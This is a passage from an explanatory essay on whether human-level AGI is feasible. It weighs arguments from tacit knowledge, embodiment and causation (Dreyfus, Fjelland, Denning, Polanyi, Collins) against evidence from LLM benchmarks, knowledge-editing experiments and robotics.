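# Is Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence Feasible? The Argument from Lived Experience and the Replies to It

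## What "human-level" and "not feasible" mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including holding a conversation, planning a journey and working out why an engine will not start. Many people in the field expect such a system within years or decades. Others, including philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, think that no computer will ever get there. Their most common reason is that human intelligence grows out of a life in which people have a body and a childhood, belong to a culture, and keep learning from what happens to them.

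The argument is nearly as old as the field. The RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted a report titled "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, recounts that the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed its publication, and that it became the institute's most requested report after it was published. Fjelland argues that Dreyfus's conclusion still holds in the age of neural networks. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "human-level" has several meanings and "not feasible" has at least five.

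### Programs, neural networks and language models

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a person writes and a computer carries out. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way. Its programmers specified how to score a board position, and the machine scored huge numbers of positions and chose the move that rated best. Such a program contains only the knowledge that somebody managed to write down.

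A neural network gets its abilities differently. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Nobody sets the weights by hand; training does that. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, use a spam filter as their example. The inputs are an email's sender, subject and text, and the correct output is what a human did with it (spam folder or not). The network starts with arbitrary weights and guesses. A formula called a loss function measures how wrong the guess was, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then comes the next email, and so on, perhaps millions of times. What training drives down is the average loss over the examples,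 which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call the empirical risk. For $n$ emails it is

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

Here $\ell_1$ is the loss on the first email, $\ell_2$ the loss on the second, and so on. A low average loss guarantees good results on new emails only if the new emails statistically resemble the old ones. Engineers call a mismatch between the two *distribution shift*. Fjelland gives the example of a network that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them.

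A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers can train it on vast amounts of text because the text already contains the correct next token for each prediction. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text.

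After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and much of the later argument depends on this. A chatbot can seem to remember what a user typed ten minutes ago because the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model for each reply, without changing the weights. The amount of text the model can take in at once is its *context window*. Developers can also store notes and documents outside the model and fetch the relevant ones into the window, which they call *retrieval*.

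### Where to set the bar

Fjelland distinguishes general from narrow AI. A narrow system handles one task or a limited area, and he counts Deep Blue, the quiz-show winner Watson and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow. He insists that progress on such systems is not progress towards AGI. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but it gives no threshold. A single LLM that translates, writes software and explains tax law is not narrow in the way a chess program is, but it may still fall well short of a person. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, partly fills this gap by describing AGI as one system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated way. The system need not copy any particular brain, and its ability only has to fall within the human range.

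Landgrebe and Smith require more. In 2019 they made open-ended dialogue a necessary condition, meaning that a machine must be able to talk with a person about any subject without the person having to make allowances for it. Their 2026 paper defines intelligence as the capacity to produce "responses adequate to the situation without any preparation". "Preparation" here has to mean preparation for that particular situation, since every adult has had decades of general preparation. This definition doesn't specify how often a system may respond inadequately and still qualify. Rapaport, who reviewed the book that the 2026 paper defends, reads Landgrebe and Smith as requiring a near-perfect emulation of human intelligence and doubts that anyone needs one. A self-driving car, for example, has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but it doesn't have to avoid them all, and some may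 be of a new kind.

Forecasters tend to define "human-level" by performance in occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a demanding version in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requiring the system to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human would qualify, since nobody is at once a top-tenth lawyer, chemist, translator and accountant. Google DeepMind's scheme instead has levels, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. "Competent AGI" beats the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" beats the 90th percentile. Todd argues that skilled people are the right comparison for work, since employers do not hire at random. The scheme's 2025 update still classed existing systems as only "emerging".

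The most detailed attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The tasks are adapted from tests that psychologists give to people. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

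| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

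The row of zeros matters most here. Memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the name of a person met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel read last week, or a formatting rule agreed on Monday. Neither model could do this, because its weights were fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as workarounds that hide the gap, because a long window takes a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience, and retrieval mainly looks up facts in a database. Someone who cares only about results might answer that a good enough workaround counts as memory. Their test is at least neutral on this in principle, since it specifies what the system must recall but not how.

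The total deserves less trust than the profile of ten scores. Equal weighting is a choice, the graders score by hand, and the examples are in English. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness by replacing the plain sum with a family of averages, which raise each score to the power $p$, take the mean, and then take the $p$-th root. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. At $p = 1/2$ the same ten scores give about 49%, and as $p$ approaches zero, the single zero brings the total to zero. So "57% of the way to AGI" mostly reflects the choice of average. The scores also date from October 2025 and cover no model newer than GPT-5.

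*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for specifying exactly whom the machine must match. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether the system must act on its own initiative or need only answer well on request.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out bodily skill and the specialised know-how of particular jobs. Leaving out bodily skill is common in the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. A system could now count as AGI without being able to fold a shirt, which weakens the argument from lived experience. But a critic can still hold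 that nobody acquires the *mental* abilities on the list without first having handled physical objects.

Another complaint is that people would also fail a strict test of generality. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and he lists things that humans cannot. In a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, the roughly one million nerve fibres from each eye to the brain are cut and joined to a device that shuffles their signals in a fixed random order. No information is lost, but the visual cortex, whose wiring is largely local, would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. People also do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route through a set of cities. Yampolskiy therefore separates human-level AI from AGI, which on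 his definition is already superintelligence.

LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, but that does little to settle this dispute. The standard here is human ability, and a machine can meet it without being universal. LeCun himself says that there is no such thing as AGI but that there may be human-level AI.

### Performance and minds

None of these definitions requires a machine to feel or understand anything, but *strong AI* requires understanding. The term comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "is a mind" and literally understands. *Weak AI* involves no such claim, but authors differ over how much it covers. Fjelland applies it to any machine that does what would take intelligence in a person, including a chess program. *Conscious AI* (2021) reserves it for machines that appear to have the full range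 of human abilities, and adds consciousness to the requirements for strong AI. Under either usage, AGI can be weak AI, as Fjelland says explicitly, although he thinks AGI and strong AI are closely related goals.

The distinction matters because an argument that machines cannot have minds may not show any limit on what they can do. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces perfect Chinese answers. Searle grants that the answers are perfect but denies that producing them amounts to understanding Chinese. Landgrebe and Smith noticed this in 2019, set consciousness aside, and argued for the stronger conclusion that no machine could produce such a conversation. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they also argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because mathematics cannot model either. Someone could accept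 that argument and still expect a machine to do every desk job.

### Five claims in one phrase

"AGI is not feasible" can mean that AGI is **logically impossible**, a contradiction in terms like a married bachelor. It can mean that AGI is **mathematically impossible**, so that the idea makes sense but a theorem rules it out, just as one rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will ever stop. It can mean that AGI is **practically unreachable**, because such a system could exist but nobody could find the right model, gather the data or pay for the computation. It can also mean that AGI is **unreachable by present methods**, either LLMs as they are or larger ones, which leaves other routes open. Some people who sound like sceptics think AGI is **possible but far off**.

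Different evidence bears on each claim. A run of surprising results from new models should shift beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive, and probably about whether present methods can achieve it. It should hardly sway someone who has a valid proof that human-level AI is impossible, though it is a good reason to recheck the premises.

Authors also tend to claim more than their arguments show. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that produce intelligence. Rapaport replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, since they never prove that no other kind of model could exist. Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper partly supports him. They argue there that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the brain's behaviour,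 not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They also say that they do not think the human mind can create the new mathematics the task would need, but this is an opinion, possibly a sound one, rather than a proof.

Fjelland uses equally strong wording when he calls AGI impossible "in principle". But the reason he gives is only that computers will not acquire human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This does not rule out a machine that does all three. To show that AGI is impossible in principle, he also needs the premise that no machine could ever do all three.

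The computer scientist Peter Denning bases his doubts about human-level AI on know-how that people gain by living and cannot write down for a machine. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but the computation required grows too fast for anyone to carry out. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that LeCun does not regard LLMs as a viable path to human-level intelligence. Bakshi (2026) similarly argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scaling alone cannot succeed, because general intelligence has twenty-three requirements and progress on one does not carry over to the others.

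| Who | What they claim | The sense it comes nearest to |
|---|---|---|
| Fjelland | Impossible in principle, because computers are not in the world | Argued: unreachable for machines without a body, upbringing and culture. Logical impossibility would need a further premise |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No adequate mathematical model of human intelligence can be had | Claimed: mathematically impossible. Argued: practically unreachable |
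| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human-like behaviour from data costs too much computation | Practically unreachable, on the strength of a mathematical proof |
| Denning | Machines cannot acquire know-how that nobody can write down | Practically unreachable |
| LeCun | LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence | Unreachable by present methods |
| Bakshi | Neither scaling nor any single advance in design is enough | Unreachable by present methods |
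| Slow forecasters | The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert says 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | Possible but far off |

Nobody in the table has shown a contradiction in the idea of AGI.

### Three parts of lived experience

"Lived experience" also needs defining, because it can mean three things, all of which appear in a nurse's first year on a hospital ward. The first is *felt experience*, such as her dread when an alarm goes off or her tiredness at five in the morning. The second is her *situation in the world*. She has hands that turn patients over, she grew up among people who fell ill, and families hold her to what she promised them. The third is *continuous learning*. In her first week she needs to check the monitor to know that a patient is getting worse, and by the following autumn she can often tell from his colour and his silence.

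She has all of these together, but a machine could have one without the others. Software that predicts which patients will deteriorate could adjust its weights every night from the ward's own records. It would learn continuously from what happens there, with no body and, as far as anyone has reason to believe, no feelings. A robot that carries linen and medicines down the same corridor has a body and a place in the ward's routine, but if its weights are frozen, it doesn't get better at the job with experience. Feeling without learning is harder to illustrate with a machine because no agreed test for feeling exists. A patient with severe amnesia comes close, since he can be frightened all afternoon and not remember it the next day.

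An objection to AGI should therefore specify which part the machine lacks and why the task needs it. Dreyfus and Fjelland argue mainly that machines lack a situation in the world. The zero for memory storage concerns only continuous learning, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as an engineering problem. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in. Felt experience is the part that machines most obviously seem to lack, but its effect on performance is the hardest to demonstrate. The nurse's dread may make her look twice at a patient, but a program could also look twice because someone trained it to.

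## The argument from knowledge that cannot be put into words

Philosophers call knowledge *tacit* when a person uses it but cannot fully state it. For example, a nurse who can tell from a patient's colour that he is getting worse would have trouble writing down what she looks for. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027), a pioneer of virtual memory, bases his case against human-level AI on tacit knowledge. He thinks AI research went wrong in 1950, when Alan Turing assumed that intelligence could exist without a body and therefore in software.

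The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, presents an argument that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions encoded in a physical form that it can process.
2. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge in such a form.
3. Human-level intelligence needs tacit knowledge.
4. So no computer will have human-level intelligence.

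Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". The conclusion follows only if "encode" means the same thing throughout the argument, but the word has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, to encode something is to store it in any physical form that a machine can process. A recording of a violin concerto encodes the sound without describing it in words. In the narrow sense, to encode knowledge is to write it down as statements or rules. Computers need knowledge to be encoded only in the wide sense, but most of the evidence that tacit knowledge is hard to encode concerns the narrow sense.

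Denning lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot reach: common sense, everyday dealings with people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. To illustrate performance skills, he describes a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce the music. He adds that a robot that imitated her would still not grasp how she feels when she plays. That may well be true, but it concerns felt experience and leaves open whether the robot could play as well as she does.

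### Polanyi's bicycle

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a thousand without being able to say how. The police of Polanyi's day worked around this by having a witness choose a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings until the picture looked right. The witness only had to recognise a match, without describing the face.

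Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle, which Fjelland retells. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left. The bicycle then runs along a curve, which brings the rider upright again, and a ride consists of a long series of such small curves. A simple calculation gives the curve that the rider needs. Going round a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ takes a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. If the rider leans at an angle $\theta$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the lean and the turn balance when

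$$\tan\theta = \frac{v^2}{g\,r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

The curvature, $1/r$, measures how tight the turn is. For a given lean, it is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees and a speed of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), the radius is roughly 10 metres. At twice the speed it is about 42 metres, so the turn is a quarter as tight. Very few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi thought knowing it would not help anyone ride better.

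The example shows that people can follow a rule they cannot state, but the rule can still be stated. Polanyi stated it, and an engineer could program it into the steering of a self-balancing bicycle. "Tacit" here describes how a particular person holds the knowledge, not whether the knowledge can be written down.

Polanyi also made the deeper claim that all explicit knowledge depends on skill. The formula for balancing a bicycle is useless to someone who cannot feel the lean and move the handlebar in time. Smith's *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024) retells Polanyi's example of trainee radiologists at a lecture. What they see in an X-ray depends on the expert's commentary, but they cannot understand the commentary until they begin to see the shapes. Polanyi concluded that such skills pass from master to pupil through personal contact and practice. This is a strong argument that a textbook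 cannot replace training. But the trainees learn by looking at many X-rays while someone tells them what is there, which is roughly how engineers train a neural network.

### Five stages from novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart turned Polanyi's observation into a five-stage model of how people acquire skills. In learning to drive, a *novice* follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. An *advanced beginner* has enough experience to use the sound of the engine too. A *competent* driver has a plan, such as getting to the airport quickly, and uses it to decide what to pay attention to. A *proficient* driver feels at once that she is entering a wet bend too fast, then works out whether to brake. An *expert* eases off the accelerator before she has thought about it.

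The Dreyfus brothers used the model to explain the trouble with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules their builders got from human experts. Fjelland reports that the brothers held that experts who try to put what they do into words usually fall back to a lower level of skill. The expert driver, when asked for her rules, gives the ones she learned as a beginner, so the resulting program drives like a beginner. Denning and John Arquilla write in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, that some expert systems for medical diagnosis and machine repair became very competent, but none performed at the level of a human expert.

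The Dreyfus model predicted the limits of expert systems well. It explains why a program built from experts' statements falls short, but it leaves open how well a program could do by learning from what experts do.

### Cyc and the problem of relevance

Many AI researchers thought that expert systems simply needed more rules and facts. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tested this idea on a large scale. Starting in the 1980s, its staff set out to compile the common-sense knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that a dropped glass tends to break. After forty years, Cyc had 25 million entries. Denning concludes that even this did not give expert systems enough background to be experts, and that Cyc confirmed that much of what makes people experts "cannot be articulated as propositions".

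The failure alone doesn't prove much, since a defender could say that common sense takes 250 million entries. After forty years, though, the defender should have to give some evidence for that. A better reason to doubt the approach is that the more facts a system stores, the harder it is to find the ones that matter.

Suppose a woman asks her housemate to put the shopping away. He knows that ice cream melts, that the cat steals chicken and that the top shelf is loose, along with millions of facts irrelevant to the job. A program working from a list of facts could not check every entry each time it picked up a tin. It could use a rule about relevance, such as "consider temperature when storing food". But that rule applies to ice cream and not to tinned soup, so the program needs another rule about when to apply it, and then a further rule about when to apply that one. Dreyfus pointed out that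 even experts who can state their rules cannot say how they tell when a rule is relevant. AI researchers ran into a closely related difficulty, the *frame problem*, when they tried to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything in the world.

Denning describes an endless regress in which the assumptions behind a conversation rest on earlier conversations, and those rest on still earlier ones. But the housemate never works through this regress, and the shopping still gets put away. If people manage without a complete set of rules for relevance, the regress cannot show that a machine needs one. It counts against machines that look up rules, which LLMs do not do. An LLM uses a component called *attention* to compute how much each earlier word in the text should influence the processing of the current one, by criteria set in training along with the other weights. Attention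 covers only what is in the context window, so anything the speaker left unsaid has to come from what training put in the weights.

Learned relevance may still fail when the situation changes. Denning and Arquilla argue that a trained network's internal rules are fixed and that retraining is too slow to help in the moment. This is the problem of distribution shift again, and it is a real one, but they underestimate one remedy. A user can describe the new situation in the context window, and an LLM can take it into account without retraining. This works only if somebody notices what has changed and mentions it.

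Denning and Arquilla's gravest example is an American drone strike in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. By their account, an algorithm marked a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber's. The human operator had a doubt but very little time, and he authorised the strike, which killed an innocent family trying to leave. Denning and Arquilla take his doubt as a sign that he sensed something in the context that the algorithm could not detect. But he had a human's full background knowledge and approved the strike anyway, so the case is poor evidence that people can be relied on to understand context where machines cannot.

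### Learning what nobody can state

Engineers got around the missing rules by training systems on labelled examples. Kambhampati (2021), in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge, such as recognising faces and voices. Babies develop in nearly the opposite order, recognising faces long before they can reason. The change came when the internet made labelled examples plentiful. A person needs only to recognise a cat to label a photograph "cat", much as Polanyi's witness needed only to recognise a nose. The system then learns from the labelled photographs, without anyone having to know the criteria.

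Fjelland accepts this up to a point. Experts at the board game Go often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge. But he limits this concession to what he calls the idealised "world of science", which he contrasts with the human world that Dreyfus had in mind. The distinction is fair, because Go has fixed rules, complete information for both players and an undisputed result, all of which a hospital ward lacks.

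Fjelland was writing in 2020, however, and language is not an idealised domain. As an example of tacit knowledge, Smith notes that English speakers voice the "th" in "this" but not in "thing", and that few of them are aware that they make the distinction. People also follow many grammatical rules that they cannot state, and researchers have fairly robust evidence that LLMs learn grammatical rules from text. So machines have acquired tacit knowledge from ordinary human life in at least one large domain. Someone who shares Fjelland's view could reply that text preserves grammar unusually well, since every sentence is an example of it, but may preserve little of what the nurse sees.

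In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied teaching, a less tidy skill than grammar. They used 700 real conversations between maths tutors and children in the first five years of school, each ending with a mistake by the child. In one, the tutor asks for 6 times 9 plus 2, and the child answers 99. For each mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Cho and colleagues gave such examples to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, they used a three-step method earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors.

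They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave different groups different guidance, and had each person reply to five mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 members after exclusions. The steps the model had inferred from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices' and experts' scores more than the experts' own account did. The same guidance also helped GPT-4o write better replies. One weakness is that GPT-4o wrote some of the guidance and also rated the replies, although the team compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors on 40 conversations. The task also consists entirely of short written messages, which suits a language model.

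The result supports Polanyi, because the experts' behaviour contained something useful that their explanations left out. It also counts against Denning, because the model learned some of it from examples and even put it into words that novices could use.

Denning expects neural networks to form a tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot understand, so that "machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs". If he is right, a machine can have tacit knowledge, just not ours. With this concession, his conclusion needs the further premise that no tacit knowledge a machine forms for itself could enable it to do what ours enables us to do. The tutoring experiment suggests that the divide is at least not complete. Denning's other arguments, including one with B. Scot Rousse in Communications of the ACM that machines cannot care about truth, concern meaning rather than whether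 a machine can acquire skill.

### Knowledge or mere imitation

A sceptic might say that a network only behaves as if it knew things. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, tries to make this claim testable with a definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as Cyc does. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour happens to match it. Davies places tacit knowledge between these two. Nobody can read the rule off by inspecting the system, but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule describes.

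Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. A network of either kind would give the same completions, but only one with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must stand for something, inputs with related meanings must go through a common mechanism, and those inputs must share a physical feature that triggers the mechanism. He thought neural networks fail the third condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that requiring identical patterns is too strict.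 An LLM turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives words with similar meanings similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

Researchers can test for a common mechanism by altering the network. If the network has memorised sentences separately, changing one stored answer should affect only that sentence, but if one mechanism produces them all, the change should spread to others. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located the place in an LLM that seemed to hold a fact and altered the weights there. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model also generated the statement that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, which was not part of the edit.

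Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it depends on loosening one of Davies's conditions. The bigger limitation for the dispute with Denning is that the location of the Eiffel Tower is very easy to put into words. It counts as tacit here only because of how the network stores it. The editing experiments are good evidence that LLMs do more than memorise sentences, but no evidence that an LLM has the kind of knowledge that the nurse cannot state.

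### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists come to know things they never write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he examined the years of effort it took to repeat twenty-year-old Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. He stresses the importance of personal contact between the scientists, but also suggests that adding a little to experimental reports could make results easier to reproduce.

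Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this work to LLMs. They distinguish knowledge that nobody has written down yet from knowledge that lives in a community. Their example of the first kind comes from an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built the laser from circuit diagrams put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser did not work. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Many builders did not understand the electrical reasons why this mattered, but anyone who spent time with the group copied the arrangement. The explanation was later published, where anyone, including an LLM, could find it. Collins and Thorne point out that frontier research keeps producing new unwritten knowledge, so a system that learns only from text is always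 somewhat behind.

Collins and Thorne take their example of community knowledge from a study Collins published in 2014. He sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done. The physicists all decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this sort of judgement mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and that LLMs lack it because they take no part in those conversations.

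This argument is about access to the conversations. It does not imply that a machine that heard them could not use them, as Collins and Thorne acknowledge. They can imagine placing an LLM in a community of physicists, where it might learn as Collins did during his 45 years among them. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins lacks too. Some of the physicists' reasons also leave written traces, since databases record who has published what and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne answer that a purely statistical filter would reject every radical idea at the start, and that physicists know they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. That seems right for a crude filter, but one could send a better-trained system the same paper to test whether it makes the same mistake.

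They also make a stronger claim, which has held up less well. They wrote that LLMs were at the level of a PhD in searching the literature but not in original thought, and Smith also predicted that the tacit side of science would be beyond AI models. Chuma and colleagues recount that in July 2026 somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the Fable AI model. The conjecture was a long-standing open problem about when one polynomial mapping can undo another. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, which was not found by searching the literature.

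Mathematics, like Go, has an exact test for a right answer, but the test only shows whether a candidate works, and something has to guide the search for candidates. Chuma and colleagues argue that in mathematical systems that pair a network with a proof checker, this guidance sits in learned weights and nobody can state it. On their account, such a system has moved the tacit part of the work into the machine without getting rid of it. They also report the mathematician Terence Tao's worry, close in spirit to Collins, that AI-generated results often come from people who cannot answer questions about them and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow, so a proof can be correct without any community knowing what to do with it.

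### Physical skill

The argument from tacit knowledge is most likely to succeed for skilled movement. Smith builds on a list of everyday tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars that AI would not manage them by the end of 2025. Musk did not take the bet. The tasks included driving reliably in an unfamiliar place with hand-lettered signs, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, and babysitting children in a strange house. Smith notes that robotics lags well behind LLMs, which he attributes partly to practical knowledge, or "knowing how". His claim that machines will *never* do such things rests instead on his mathematical argument with Landgrebe.

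Denning says that we do not know how to encode the bodily knowledge behind a skilled performance. Roboticists often get round this the way engineers did with faces. An operator steers a robot arm through a task many times while the system records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a network until it produces similar movements from similar images, so the operator never has to explain details such as how hard to squeeze a sponge.

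Getting a robot to do something once is much easier than getting it to do it reliably, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a job takes $n$ steps, the robot gets each step right with probability $p$, and it cannot recover from a mistake. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole job with probability

$$p^{\,n}, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A robot that is right 99% of the time at each step would fail at a hundred-step job more often than it succeeded. In practice, a small slip also puts the robot's arm in a position the operator never demonstrated, which makes the next slip more likely. People recover well from slips, and a robot needs either to do the same or to be far more accurate. A high success rate on a short task in a familiar laboratory counts against the claim that machines cannot learn tacit skill at all, but gives little reason to expect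 a robot babysitter. Marcus's tasks are a better test because they require reliability in places the system has never seen.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial that tested whether an LLM can help people acquire physical skill. In the trial, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, and help from an LLM made no significant difference on the main outcome. This fits Polanyi's view that instructions are a poor substitute for practice beside someone who knows the trade. Written guidance did help novices in the tutoring experiment, but the skill there consisted of writing a good reply.

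The trial is weaker evidence than it may look. A real difference can fail to reach significance, particularly with a sample of this size, and the models dated from mid-2025. More importantly, the trial measured what novices could do with a model's advice, not what a machine could learn to do with a robot arm and enough demonstrations. Being unable to pass on a skill in words does not show a lack of that skill, since Denning's violinist cannot pass hers on in words either.

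## The argument that computers have no body, childhood or culture

Hubert Dreyfus's main objection was that computers could not acquire intelligence at all, because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. Building a robot that played as well as Denning's violinist would not have answered this objection. Fjelland sums it up by saying that computers "are not in the world", and he adds his own argument about cause and effect.

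Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that we can have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because we grow up in a culture where we handle such things. A carpenter's daughter sees the hammer next to nails and boards, hits her thumb with it, and learns that her father hammers because somebody needs a roof. A list of the hammer's properties, such as its weight and the hardness of the steel, would leave this out. This seems right as a description of how people usually come to understand hammers, but the claim that there is no other way to understand them is harder to defend.

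Fjelland illustrates the importance of context with a story by the American writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients with nightmares, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. He does his best, but they all seem to get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and his patients are prisoners there. As Fjelland says, no amount of brain chemistry could replace that fact. But readers learn it from one written sentence, and hardly any of them have been in a camp. Fjelland answers that we partly understand the prisoners because we also live in the world. The story can't test this answer, because a machine could read the same sentence, and the dispute is about whether it would then understand.

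### Causes and correlations

Fjelland's causal argument is easier to test. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-like intelligence requires a grasp of causes.
2. Correlations alone do not distinguish a cause from its effect.
3. To identify a cause, one has to intervene, which means changing one thing and seeing what happens to another.
4. Computers cannot intervene, because they are not in the world.
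5. So computers cannot have human-like intelligence.

The second premise is a matter of simple algebra. Write $P(E\mid C)$ for the probability of $E$ given $C$. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers do, so if $C$ is smoking and $E$ is cancer,

$$P(E\mid C) > P(E\mid \text{not } C)$$

This holds exactly when $P(C \text{ and } E) > P(C)\,P(E)$, and swapping $C$ and $E$ leaves that condition unchanged. So cancer also raises the probability of smoking, in that a lung cancer patient is more likely than other people to be a smoker, but nobody concludes that lung cancer makes people smoke.

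Two things can also be correlated because of a third factor. Researchers at Google estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. In 2013 their model estimated twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the American health authorities did. According to Fjelland, the model had probably picked up seasonal data with no causal link to flu, so it was partly detecting winter.

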